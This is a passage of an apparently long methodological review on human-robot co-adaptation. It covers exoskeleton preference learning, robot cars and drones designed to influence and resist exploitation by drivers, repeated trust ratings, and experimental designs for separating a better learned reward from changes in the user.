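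The gap between Ingraham and colleagues' two groups is harder to attribute to skill. Newman (2022), in *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, an article that includes an interview with the research team, describes the second group as people who already had experience with exoskeletons, but according to Exoskeleton Report, it included people who had only heard of them. People who have never worn an exoskeleton have no practice with one, so if they choose a stronger push, it is more likely because they expect it to help, because they are less afraid of it, or because people who read about exoskeletons also tend to like strong ones. The groups were not randomly assigned, so any of these could explain part of the gap.

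Several methods for learning preferences can't separate the two explanations because they relate settings directly to choices. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), 13 people were shown pairs of settings and had to choose one from each pair. After fewer than 50 questions, the method found settings that people preferred to random ones 88% of the time. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used choices between pairs of torque patterns to learn a separate reward function for each of eight people. Both methods quickly find a setting that someone likes now. When that person later likes a different one, the methods can't be used to explain why, because they don't record what the settings did to the person's body.

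### Giving recent data more weight

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, split the problem in the way that the example above does. Their method learns two models of each user at once. The forward model predicts what a setting will do to the person, in measured outcomes such as energy cost. The inverse model infers how much the person values those outcomes from their choices between settings that they have tried. The probability that someone prefers outcome a to outcome b is

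P(a over b) = σ(β[r(φₐ) − r(φ_b)]),

where φ stands for the measured outcomes, r is the person's reward function, β is how reliably they choose the better option, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the robot has learned both models, it picks the setting whose predicted outcomes have the highest reward.

Because practice changes what a setting does to someone, the method gives recent measurements more weight when it fits the forward model. It does this by estimated progress in learning, not by the clock. After c trials, the person's progress is

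α̂ = 1 − e^(−c/T),

where T is a time constant that the algorithm chooses by checking which value predicts held-out measurements best. A measurement from a time when the person's progress was far from its present level gets little weight. The weight falls off as a bell curve with width h, down to a small minimum so that the algorithm never discards old data completely.

Suppose that T is 67 trials, h is 0.2 and the person has just finished trial 200, which puts their progress at 0.95.

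| Measurement from trial | Estimated progress then | Weight, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | Minimum |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

At trial 200, a measurement from trial 150 keeps almost all its weight, because the person had nearly stopped improving by then. At trial 100, a measurement from trial 50 has only a sixth of its original weight, because the person was changing quickly. A rule that discounted data only by age would either discard useful measurements from an experienced user or rely on a beginner's measurements for too long.

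Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users, whose responses drifted over 200 trials from a beginner's pattern to an expert's. At two minutes a trial, this would take 400 minutes of walking, slightly longer than the 330 minutes that Poggensee and Collins's continued-tuning group needed to adapt to their tuned settings. Weighting recent data more heavily reduced the forward model's error late in the process, and the algorithm did nearly as well as a version that was given the true rate of drift. The improvement was modest, partly because measurement noise limited how accurate any version could be.

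The test suited the method because the simulated users improved along the same kind of exponential curve that the algorithm uses to estimate progress. Real people may improve in jumps or get worse again, as some did in the restarted-tuning group, and the simulations do not show how well the weighting works in those cases.

The method also assumes that all the drift comes from changes in skill. The simulated users' reward functions never changed, and the inverse model gives choices from the first and last trials equal weight. Equal weighting is right for someone who has become better at walking with a strong push, because their early choices are still good evidence about which outcomes they value. But if someone's taste has changed, the algorithm would average their old taste with the new one.

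Even a pure gain in skill can look like a change in preference if researchers do not measure the outcome that improved. Suppose they record energy use but not steadiness. A practised user chooses the strong push because it no longer makes them wobble, but the inverse model has no steadiness score, so its estimates will show a stronger preference for something it does measure. In the simulations, leaving out an outcome that users cared about sharply increased the error in predicting their choices, while including irrelevant outcomes did much less harm.

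The method also needs many trials. When it had to learn about eight outcomes, it took about 413 trials to predict 90% of a simulated user's choices correctly, compared with 958 when it chose settings at random. At two minutes each, 413 trials take nearly 14 hours. About 50 trials were enough when the test left out choices between nearly equal options, but those would still take 100 minutes, most of the time that Poggensee and Collins's participants needed to become experts with the generic setting. The method would therefore collect most of its evidence about a beginner's preferences while that person was still learning to use the device.

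Park and Collins have not yet tried the method on real people. They expect that in such trials it will be hard to tell the algorithm's mistakes from the user's adaptation.

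## When people learn to work around the robot

People who practise with an exoskeleton usually get more of the help its designers intended. A driver who shares a road with a robot car has less reason to cooperate, because the driver's goals may differ from the car's programmed goals. Once the driver knows what the car will do, they can use that to get past it.

### A car that expects the same reply every time

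Many planners for robot cars treat each encounter as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower picks the best reply. The car is the leader. For each plan it could carry out, it works out which reply would earn the driver the most, and then chooses the plan whose predicted reply is best for the car. In symbols, it picks the plan u that maximizes

R_car(u, b(u)),

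where b(u) is the driver's best reply to u.

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, used this method in a simulated car that slows people down, as a real one might to keep traffic below the speed limit. The car's reward fell as the person's speed rose, and it lost 10 points for a collision. In the car's model, the person gained points for speed and lost 100 for a collision.

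Suppose a driver is approaching from behind in the left lane and can score 10 points by carrying on or 4 by braking. If the robot car stays in the right lane, the driver does best to carry on. If it pulls into the left lane, carrying on causes a crash and scores 10 − 100 = −90, so the driver does best to brake. The robot car scores more when the driver is slow, so it pulls out.

This calculation ignores past encounters, so if the two cars start in the same positions, it gives the same answer on the tenth encounter as on the first. But by the tenth encounter the driver can anticipate the merge, move to the right lane early and pass the car there. The model also assumes that the driver already knows the car's plan. On a road both move at once and the driver has to guess, so the merge probably works at first because the driver guesses poorly.

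### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

Sagheb and colleagues tested whether the car's influence lasts. Each participant met it 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose to yield or pass. Another 10 people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got along the road. Everyone earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

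Online participants passed the car more often in their last encounters than in their first (p < 0.001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.248), where people had rarely yielded from the start. The researchers suggest that people thought they had the right of way there. The in-person drivers got significantly further by the end in all three settings, including the roundabout. Distance can keep rising after a driver has stopped yielding, so it may reflect a change that the online participants' choice between two buttons could not show.

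A driver who is still getting used to a simulator will also get further with each attempt. To rule this out, the researchers had the in-person drivers practise with no robot car on the road until they reached expert-level scores. Later gains were then more likely to come from learning about the robot car than from learning to steer. The drivers could still have improved at driving around other vehicles in general, and the experiment had no comparison car that drove without trying to slow them.

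An earlier study shows that people can exploit a robot and still speak well of it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play 20 rounds of an online game in which their car and a robot car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The closer car has the right of way. They earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. For 18 participants, the robot car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if the person drove onto it. Sixteen of them forced it back, all more than once. Afterwards, 91% of this group described the car's driving as fair, but only 32% said the same of their own.

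### Making the robot harder to predict

If drivers get past the car because they can anticipate it, one remedy is to make it less predictable. Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The simplest adds random noise to the car's actions, within a safety limit. Another rewards the car for following paths that differ from its earlier ones. The third rewards it for keeping the person unsure about its goals, such as how much weight it gives to avoiding a collision.

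The third method measures the person's uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the possibilities seem equally likely. The entropy is 0.29 bits if someone is 95% sure that a robot will give way, and 1 bit if they think the odds are even. The robot multiplies the entropy by a weight and adds the result to its reward for the task. In simulations with five kinds of artificial driver, this method held people back significantly better than the original planner or added noise did.

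The researchers then tested it on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone crossed their path. If a person insisted on going first, the drone had to reverse. Each person had 25 encounters with the original planner, which always gave way at the same distance, and 25 with the unpredictable one, which switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range.

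The original drone spent significantly more time reversing (p < 0.001), but that test treated hundreds of crossings by the same 11 people as independent, so the p-value overstates the certainty. The evidence that people gradually learned to push past the original drone is weaker. The drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The study does show that the unpredictable drone kept the right of way more often.

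### Treating the person's strategy as a hidden state

Entropy is a shortcut. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, work out what the shortcut approximates. They describe the person with two hidden variables. The first, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the set of rules by which they change strategy, such as "slow down when the car merges". Both can change after every step:

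z(next) = g(s, robot's action, person's action, z, φ)

φ(next) = h(s, robot's action, person's action, φ),

where s is the physical situation, such as the positions of the cars. The robot can observe s but has to infer z and φ from what the person does. It then plans for the highest total reward over the whole series of encounters, so it can give up a merge today if merging would teach the driver to block it next week.

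In one simulation, an artificial driver normally reacts to the robot car. If the car has merged in front of the driver in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver starts to act first and leaves the car to react. A crash makes the driver cautious again. A planner with a fixed φ would keep merging and fail to anticipate the driver's switch to acting first.

Older methods are special cases. The Stackelberg planner drops φ and assumes that the person already knows the robot's plan. Some methods learn how z changes but keep φ constant. The table-carrying robot's model similarly gives each person one fixed adaptability. All of these models keep the person's reward fixed, unlike models in which what the person wants can also change.

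The exact calculation is often too slow for a real robot, but it reduces to a task reward plus an entropy bonus, as with the drone, if we assume that the hidden variables will become known two steps ahead. The framework's first user study is the same drone experiment, with the same 11 people and the same results, so it adds no new evidence.

In the second study, which is new, twenty people each drove 30 highway and 30 intersection encounters with each of three cars, or 180 encounters per person. One car used the Stackelberg planner, one used the same planner with added noise, and one used a near-exact version of the framework. All three slowed people down at first. By the end, drivers had found ways around the first two, but the third still crossed the intersection ahead of them. Overall, people made less progress against the third car than against either of the others (p < 0.001). It also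 had fewer collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car.

Participants found the framework's car harder to predict than the other two and agreed more strongly that they had changed their driving because of it. Random noise did not have the same effect, so it seems to be a poor substitute for a robot that changes its strategy.

### The price in comfort and trust

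One objection is that people dislike machines they can't predict. The drone study and the two driving studies included no questions about comfort or trust, but Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) asked about them in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. Thirty people used a driving simulator in which a robot car tried to merge in front of them. Each person faced three versions of the car, and each version made 20 attempts in a row. One version was predictable and accommodating, and one was unpredictable. The third switched between the two, becoming unpredictable when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

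| Car | Comfort | Tension | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Switching | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one (p = 0.811), and drivers trusted it more (p = 0.0128). Mun and colleagues present this as preserving trust, but the switching car's median trust rating was 3 on a seven-point scale, which is below the midpoint.

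Drivers rated the predictable car highest, but they also exploited it, gaining more ground on it over repeated encounters. The trust question measured whether drivers thought the car behaved safely, and a driver who has learned that a car always gives way has good reason to think so. If the designers had judged the three cars by approval alone, they would have picked the one that was worst at merging.

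Mun and colleagues argue that predictability itself leads people to exploit a self-driving car. In their simulation, a predictable, assertive car did no better than a predictable, accommodating one. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure what the car would do and aggressive when sure, so this result was largely built in.

Cooper and colleagues' study suggests that people may exploit a robot more because it gives way than because it is predictable. A second group met a car that was also easy to predict, but it honked when someone forced it off the bridge and, in the next round, blocked the bridge until that person could earn no more than 2 cents. Of the 31 people who bullied this car once, 14 never did so again, compared with none of the 16 who bullied the cautious car (p = 0.0016). Of the people who met it, 85% called its driving fair, not significantly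 fewer than the 91% for the cautious car. The stakes were a few cents, and people can find a car's driving fair without being comfortable with it, but a firm, predictable robot may be able to influence people without losing their approval.

### Ratings over repeated sessions

Few studies ask people for the same rating over several weeks. The largest here is *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023). Sixty students taught a robot arm to recognize 25 household objects, five in each of five sessions, spread over 25 days on average. They then asked it to point to objects by name. For a third of the students, the robot learned only from the current session's pictures and so forgot earlier objects. For another third, it stored a compact summary of each object, and for the rest, it kept every picture and retrained on all of them.

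Trust in the forgetful robot fell from 2.52 to 1.51 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from about 50% to about 25%. Trust in the robot with the summaries fell significantly only between the first and fourth sessions (3.07 to 2.63), and its accuracy stayed near 50%. Trust in the retraining robot did not change significantly, although its accuracy dropped from about 60% to about 45%.

After one session, people rated the three robots about equally competent and usable. By the fifth, the forgetful one scored 3.27 out of 7 for competence, against 4.49 and 4.63 for the others, and its usability score had fallen from 73 to 59 out of 100. A study that stopped after the first session would have missed both differences. In this case people were better informed when they gave the later ratings, because the robot had actually got worse.

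Participants could choose which objects to test, and in later sessions many people with the forgetful robot tested more new objects than old ones. Whatever their reasons, this tested its memory less, and for these people the robot was about as accurate as the one with the summaries.

Ratings can also rise while the robot stays the same. Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, 2026) had six blind people walk through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When a crowd blocked the way, they could speak up themselves or press a button to make the robot say "Excuse me, please move." Over the three weeks, they agreed more strongly that it was better for the robot to ask (p = 0.0016). Several explained that its voice carried better in a noisy room. Their confidence in difficult situations and their general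 impressions of the robot showed no reliable trend.

The study had only six participants, and each week the interviewers reminded them of their earlier answers and asked whether their views had changed, which may have prompted some of the shifts. The ratings also did not always match behaviour. One man, who said in the first week that he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people, was among those whose agreement rose most, but he let the robot speak for him in none of his encounters in the first week, 57% in the second and 12.5% in the third.

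Repeated sessions with a robot sometimes change people's ratings very little. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), most ratings of people's relationship with a robot did not change significantly between two sessions, and the only one that did increased by less than 5%.

### Choosing when to ask

Trust in the forgetful robot fell over five sessions, while trust in the table-carrying robot rose over two trials among people who had resisted it. Researchers therefore can't use a standard correction to estimate later ratings from early ones.

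A rating taken at the end of a session may also mostly reflect the last few minutes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured trust repeatedly in two groups of 19 people. Trust dropped sharply after the robot broke it and then partly recovered, further in the group that heard an explanation (p = 0.0263 at the last measurement). *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) likewise found that a success quickly raised trust and a failure sharply lowered it.

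The right time to ask for a rating depends on the claim it is meant to support. To claim that a robot learned what someone wanted at the start, researchers need a rating from after that person has seen enough of the robot to judge it, but before they have found ways around its mistakes. To claim that people will go on using the robot, researchers should wait until behaviour has levelled off, and show that it has. Comparing first and last encounters, as the first driving study did, can't show this, because drivers might have gone on changing after the twelfth encounter in each setting.

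Researchers who publish a rating should also report how many encounters and days came before it, any change to the robot in that time, and why they asked at that point. Asking at several points avoids relying on a single moment, but it also reminds people of the question. Comparing their answers with those of a second group asked only at the end would show how much the repeated asking had changed them.

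## Experiments that separate a better reward from a changed person

Repeated ratings can show that approval rose, but the rise may come from a change in the robot, the person or both. To separate these causes, we can write a rating as g(π, z), where π is the robot's behaviour and z is the person's state, which includes their strategy, expectations, skill and preferences. A typical study begins with an untrained robot and a newcomer, whose rating is g(π₀, z₀), and ends with a trained robot and a practised user, whose rating is g(π₁, z₁).

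### Two ways to split the change

The change in the rating can be written as

g(π₁, z₁) − g(π₀, z₀) = [g(π₁, z₀) − g(π₀, z₀)] + [g(π₁, z₁) − g(π₁, z₀)].

The first bracket is the new robot's effect on someone who has not adapted. The second is the effect of the person's change when they work with the new robot.

This equation holds for any value of g(π₁, z₀), because the term is added once and subtracted once. Researchers therefore can't divide the total using only the two ratings they collect. They also need g(π₁, z₀), the rating a newcomer would give the finished robot. They can't get it if the robot learned by working with this person, because the weeks of corrections that turned π₀ into π₁ also turned z₀ into z₁, and the person is no longer a newcomer by the time the finished robot exists.

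The same difficulty arises whenever researchers want to break an effect into its parts. As *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains, each person has one outcome with a treatment and another without it, and researchers can observe only one of the two.

The change can also be split in the other order, with the person changing first:

g(π₁, z₁) − g(π₀, z₀) = [g(π₀, z₁) − g(π₀, z₀)] + [g(π₁, z₁) − g(π₀, z₁)].

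This version needs g(π₀, z₁), the practised user's rating of the original robot. Researchers can get it by saving the original program and running it again at the end. The two splits give the same answer only if the robot's improvement changes a practised user's rating by as much as a newcomer's.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, two robots do the same household job. One uses a reward learned from its user's own demonstrations, and the other uses a reward learned from a stranger's. People gave all the demonstrations before they met a robot, and neither robot changes after the first day. Separate groups rate them on a seven-point scale, before and after a month of practice.

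| Robot's reward | Before practice | After practice | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| A stranger's | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 0.1 | |

The first robot did the same thing all month, so its whole rise of 1.5 points came from changes in the person. Researchers who ran a before-and-after study of that robot alone might well credit the learned reward. The robot with the wrong reward gained even more, perhaps because it had more faults for people to learn to work around.

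After practice, the two rewards get almost the same ratings. If ratings in each group have a standard deviation of one point, a study needs about 16 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 1.0, and about 1,600 per group for the same chance of detecting the gap of 0.1.

The split also depends on which change is counted first. In the example, going from a newcomer with the stranger's reward (3.0) to a practised user with their own (5.5) is a rise of 2.5 points. If the robot changes first, the better reward accounts for 1.0 of those points and practice for 1.5. If the person changes first, practice accounts for 2.4 and the better reward for 0.1. Both calculations are correct. The reward's share is 40% in the first, which measures its value to a newcomer, and 4% in the second, which measures its value to someone who has already adapted.

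Statisticians sometimes avoid choosing an order by reporting the overlap separately. Here the better reward alone adds 1.0, practice alone adds 2.4, and the two together add 0.9 less than the sum. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes Tyler VanderWeele's four-part version of this, which gives such an interaction its own term. Reporting the overlap separately is more honest than choosing an order, but it still requires all four ratings in the table.

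### What each design measures

Each common study design supplies some of these ratings and needs an assumption to stand in for the others.

| Design | What it measures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the robot fixed | How much the person changes with that robot | People change in the same way with a robot that learns |
| Substitute a wrong or a stranger's reward | The gap between two rewards at one stage | The two rewards really differ for this person |
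| Record preferences beforehand | Whether the finished robot does what the person first wanted | The person knew what they wanted |
| Ask for new demonstrations afterwards | What the person now does | People demonstrate what they want, not what they expect the robot to need |
| Give everyone both robots, in different orders | The average gap over two sessions | The first robot affects ratings of the second equally in both orders |
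| Bring in fresh raters | What newcomers think of the finished robot | Newcomers want what the original person wanted |
| Simulate the person | All four ratings | Real people adapt as the simulated one does |

Whatever the design, novelty and participants' wish to please the experimenter also affect ratings. The novelty faded over weeks in the school trials described in *The robot that stayed*.

### Keeping the robot the same

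In the exoskeleton experiment, the group whose controller never changed showed the effect of practice directly. *Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System* (2014) describes an earlier use of the same idea in software. Fifteen people played a game in which they wrote the 26 lowercase letters in random order. The recognizer learned their handwriting while they learned to write letters it could read. The researchers compared this with a condition in which the recognizer could not adapt, so any improvement there had to come from the people. They say that a separate control group, whose recognizer never changed, would have been better.

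A separate group matters because z₁ depends on the robot. Someone practising with a fixed handwriting recognizer has to write a neater *r*, which they may never need to do if the recognizer learns. A fixed-robot group therefore shows how much people adapt to a fixed robot, which may be more or less than they adapt to one that learns.

Fitting a model of both sides adapting, without a control group, may not show how the person changed. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, examines an experiment by Madduri and colleagues in which people controlled a computer with the electrical activity of their muscles while its decoder adapted to them. Waggoner argues that the experiment's procedure correctly recovers how the person and the decoder behave as a pair, but does not in general identify how the person adapts, because more than one account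 of the person can fit the same joint data. A researcher who wants to know what the person contributed therefore has to vary something else in the experiment.

### Changing the robot between trials

In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the control policy of a robotic hand they had built to strap to the forearm. The wearer moves the arm, the hand controls when and how it grasps a tool, and the wearer nods to switch the tool on. The 44 participants drilled a hole, lit candles, scooped ice cream, measured the temperature of some water, and sprayed and wiped a whiteboard. They did all five tasks three times, each time with a different policy, and the researchers balanced the order so that each policy came first, second and third about equally often. This spreads the effect of practice evenly over the policies, so researchers can estimate the effects of practice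 and policy separately.

The average time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 235 in the third, a 23.3% improvement (p < 0.001). The fastest and slowest policies differed by 12.5%, which was not significant (p = 0.273). Koczy and colleagues conclude that practice contributed more to performance than the choice of policy did.

That is probably true of these three policies, but they were closely related. All three learned from the same 250 demonstrations and differed only in how the researchers had altered the backgrounds of the training images. The test for a difference in speed also treated the policies as if separate people had used them, which lost the advantage of having each person use all three. The policies did differ in reliability, with one completing 93.6% of tasks and the other two about 84% (p = 0.020).

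Participants answered the questionnaire only once, after the last trial, so the study has no rating of each policy at each stage of practice. The questionnaire did include a question about which policy was best. Of the 43 people who chose one, 22 picked the policy they used last, 13 the second and 8 the first. If the order had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

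In a three-way choice, half the votes went to whichever policy people tried last. Koczy and colleagues call this recency bias, and memory may partly explain it. Practice could also produce it, because people were better at positioning the hand by the third trial, so whichever policy they had then would have seemed to work better. The researchers had balanced the order, so this did not favour any one policy, and the most reliable policy received 16 votes, the same as the fastest. Studies of reward learning usually can't balance the order this way, because the trained robot necessarily comes after the untrained one.

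### Giving people someone else's reward

The second row of the invented table describes a robot with a stranger's reward. The closest real experiment is in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). Fifteen students drove through 14 traffic situations in a simulator. They returned at a later date to ride as passengers in simulated self-driving cars with four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving, without being told that any of the styles was theirs.

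In pilot tests, some people recognized their own driving from quirks such as stopping too early because the simulator's brake was stiff. So the researchers disguised the driving by changing the scenery, smoothing the recorded paths and adjusting the controls. Any study that compares a person's own reward with a stranger's needs similar precautions, because people may approve of a robot more if they think it learned from them.

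Basu and colleagues found that in each situation, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% of them were wrong about which style that was. The style they thought was theirs correlated strongly with the style they preferred (r = 0.86) and much less with their actual driving (r = 0.40). Overall, they preferred a more defensive style than they drove (p = 0.012).

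If people rate a robot with their own reward no higher than one with a stranger's, they may have adapted to both. But the reward may also have been wrong from the start, because they don't want to be driven the way they drive. All the ratings came from people new to these cars, so the experiment doesn't show how people rate them after practice.

The gap can also shrink because the stranger wants much the same as the person does, as most people would with a full cup of coffee, or because people don't notice the difference. In the simulator study in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only 15% of participants detected clear differences between driving styles, while 65% reported partial ones. Researchers can check for both by adding a robot whose reward is wrong on purpose, such as one that carries the cup straight over the laptop. If people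 rate that robot as highly as the others, their ratings can't be used to detect a bad reward, and a small gap between own and stranger isn't evidence for or against adaptation.

### Recording preferences beforehand

Participants in the table-carrying studies said at the start which way they wanted to turn the table, so researchers could count how many switched. Researchers can also compare the finished robot's behavior with these initial preferences, regardless of what participants say at the end.

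In *Living with Robots*, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007) had a robot approach 12 people in an ordinary house and asked them to press a button when it had come close enough. Each person did this in weeks 1, 2 and 5. The second measurement was a check on whether their first answers were consistent. Between the second and third measurements, they had five other sessions of about an hour, in which they did things such as playing a game with the robot, watching television with it and helping it through a door. The average preferred distance was 565 mm in week 1, 570 mm in week 2 and 514 mm in week 5. The change fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), which is unsurprising with 12 people. In another experiment, *More Than a Feeling*, 28 people let a robot come to 0.35 m the first time and 0.19 m the second (p < 0.001).

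A robot that learned its stopping distance from Koay and colleagues' participants in week 1 would have stopped about 5 cm too far away by week 5. It would still match their recorded week 1 preference, but not their week 5 preference. Neither comparison can show why their preferences changed. The participants may have come to want the robot nearer, or they may have wanted the same feeling of safety throughout and learned that 514 mm was enough to provide it.

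First preferences can also be a poor standard. When 33 people first met one of the robots, they let the mechanical-looking ones come closer than the humanoid ones (p = 0.002). Among the 12 who continued, this difference had faded by weeks 2 and 5. A designer who relied on the first meeting would have built in a distinction that users soon dropped. Koay and colleagues warn that settings suited to a first encounter may come to annoy people who know the robot well.

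Asking people a question before an intervention can also change the answer they give afterward. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) discusses a survey experiment by Clifford and colleagues on foreign aid. Some people learned that aid takes up less than 1% of the federal budget and then said whether spending should rise or fall. Others answered the question both before and after they got the information. The estimated effect of the information differed substantially between the two designs. People may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given, though Ho and Min note that the mechanism is unclear.

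Researchers who did not ask for people's judgement beforehand sometimes try to recover it later. Health researchers use a "then-test", in which patients rate their present state and then rate their state before treatment by the same present standards. It is meant to deal with response shift, the change in internal standards that Kharyal and colleagues allow for in robot ratings. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines response shift more broadly, as any change in scores that a change in the thing measured does not fully explain. In its example, a patient rates their back pain 5 out of 10, has an attack of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3, because "the worst pain imaginable" now means something worse.

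When the then-test is applied to a robot, a practised user judges the original robot from memory, which gives g(π₀, z₁). It does not measure the missing term, g(π₁, z₀). Its reliance on memory can also bias the result, because people who expect to have improved tend to recall their past as worse than it was, as Vanier and colleagues note. Another study of the method is titled *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*. Having people work with the saved original robot again, or rate recordings of it, at least avoids relying on memory.

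### Asking for new demonstrations

Another way to find out whether a person's preferences have changed is to have them demonstrate the task again after they have worked with the robot, and learn a second reward. If the second reward matches the first, their preferences seem to be the same. A different reward doesn't establish that their preferences changed, because people demonstrating a task to a robot are also teaching it, and they teach according to what they think it knows.

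In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a robot indicate what it thought the correct next action was while a person was teaching it. In one of their two studies, the robot did this with its gaze. They found that such feedback can improve both people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot could do. The demonstrations changed even though the feedback gave people no reason to want something different.

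Something similar happens with the coffee robot. Suppose its owner has noticed that it swings wide at the corner of the table. When asked for new demonstrations, the owner guides the arm tighter round the corner than they would like, to correct for the habit. An algorithm that assumes these paths are the ones the owner prefers will infer that the owner now wants the cup close to the edge. Or suppose the owner has got used to moving the laptop before the robot arrives. The new demonstrations then contain no laptop, so they provide no information about it for the second reward. Merker and colleagues describe this as a general cause of ambiguity, since demonstrations don't show how much a feature matters if it stays constant or out of reach.

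In their coffee experiment, Merker and colleagues used a prompt that named the feature the robot was unsure about. They call the prompt a causal intervention because it directs attention to the feature, and so separates people who don't care about it from people who had overlooked it. The same prompt is useful after people have adapted to a robot. If an owner is asked to show how the arm should move past a laptop, with a laptop on the table, and still lets the cup go over it, that is much stronger evidence that they no longer mind.

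Researchers can also test whether a change in the demonstrations depends on the circumstances that produced it. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), one group of teachers received guidance on which demonstrations to give, then lost it, and the researchers hoped the improvement would last. Between the first phase and the last, when nobody had guidance, the guided group's teaching did not change significantly more than the control group's. The equivalent test for the coffee robot would be to tell the owner that its habit at the corner has been fixed, show that it has, and ask for demonstrations again. If the tight turns disappear, they were compensation for the robot. The test is imperfect because some people will not believe that the habit has been fixed.

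### Carryover between robots

Many studies avoid some of these problems by having each person try both robots and compare them. They use counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each robot, so that the order doesn't favour either one. Counterbalancing works only under a condition that Ho and Min describe.

Carryover is the effect of a session with one robot on how a person behaves with or rates the next robot. Ho and Min define it as the difference between a person's result in the second session and the result they would have had in that session without having had the first. Nobody observes that hypothetical result, because everyone in the study had a first session, so it is the same kind of missing term as g(π₁, z₀).

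Counterbalancing cancels carryover only if the carryover is equally large in both directions. The invented example does not meet this condition. Suppose that half the people start with the stranger's reward and half with their own, and that a month's practice with either robot is just as useful for the other.

| Order | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's reward, then own | 3.0 | 5.5 |
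| Own reward, then stranger's | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The robot with the person's own reward averages 4.75 and the robot with a stranger's reward averages 4.2. The gap of 0.55 falls between the newcomer's gap of 1.0 and the practised user's gap of 0.1. Practice with the first robot adds 1.5 points to the rating of the own-reward robot and 2.4 to the rating of the stranger's-reward robot, so the two carryovers don't cancel. If practice had added 1.5 to both, the gap would have been 1.0 in both sessions, and the average would have been right.

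The usual remedy is a break between the sessions, known as a washout period. It suits effects that fade, such as tiredness or the effects of a drug. Ho and Min caution that time alone may not remove changes in behaviour, and learning about a robot is such a change. Five of the hip-exosuit wearers kept nearly all their improvement after five months away, so a break of a week or two would hardly have made them newcomers again.

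Published studies show both symmetrical and lopsided results. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) compared two versions of a robot with 32 people. Of the 16 who used System 1 first, 6 preferred it, 8 preferred System 2 and 2 had no preference. Of the 16 who used System 2 first, 7 preferred it, 8 preferred System 1 and 1 had no preference. In both groups, slightly more people preferred the system they used second than the one they used first. The researchers call the effect of order negligible. The counts are close, but in groups this small an order effect of 30 percentage points could easily go undetected.

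In *VR Calm Plus* (2026), forty people used two versions of a virtual-reality program for relieving stress, one of which had an object to squeeze. Ratings of fear, guilt, hostility and sadness changed significantly less in the group that used the squeezable version first. The researchers call this an asymmetrical carryover effect and argue that it supports the value of the squeezable version. It may, but it also makes an average over both sessions hard to interpret. Their comparison of the two groups on the first session alone is more reliable.

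### Fresh raters

When carryover is a worry, Ho and Min likewise suggest discarding the second session and comparing people on their first. By the same reasoning, researchers can estimate the missing term by taking the finished robot to people who have never worked with it and asking them to rate it. These people are still in something like state z₀, so their average rating estimates g(π₁, z₀).

This works well when everyone wants roughly the same thing from the robot, such as a drink that arrives unspilled. It works badly when the robot learned its reward from one person. If that person likes fast delivery and the fresh rater likes slow delivery, a perfectly learned reward will get a low score. Researchers could instead describe the person's preferences to the raters and ask how well the robot satisfies them. But the ratings would then depend on the description, and if the person writes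 it after adapting to the robot, it will reflect that adaptation.

A compromise is to match each fresh rater with an original participant whose first-day answers were similar. This requires recording preferences beforehand and recruiting enough fresh raters to find good matches. It also assumes that people who start with similar preferences would have gone on to rate the robot similarly.

### Simulating a person who adapts

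Researchers can reset a simulated person to how they were before adapting to a robot. They can therefore run the same household through the same month with different robots, or with none, and obtain every term in the split between a better reward and a changed person.

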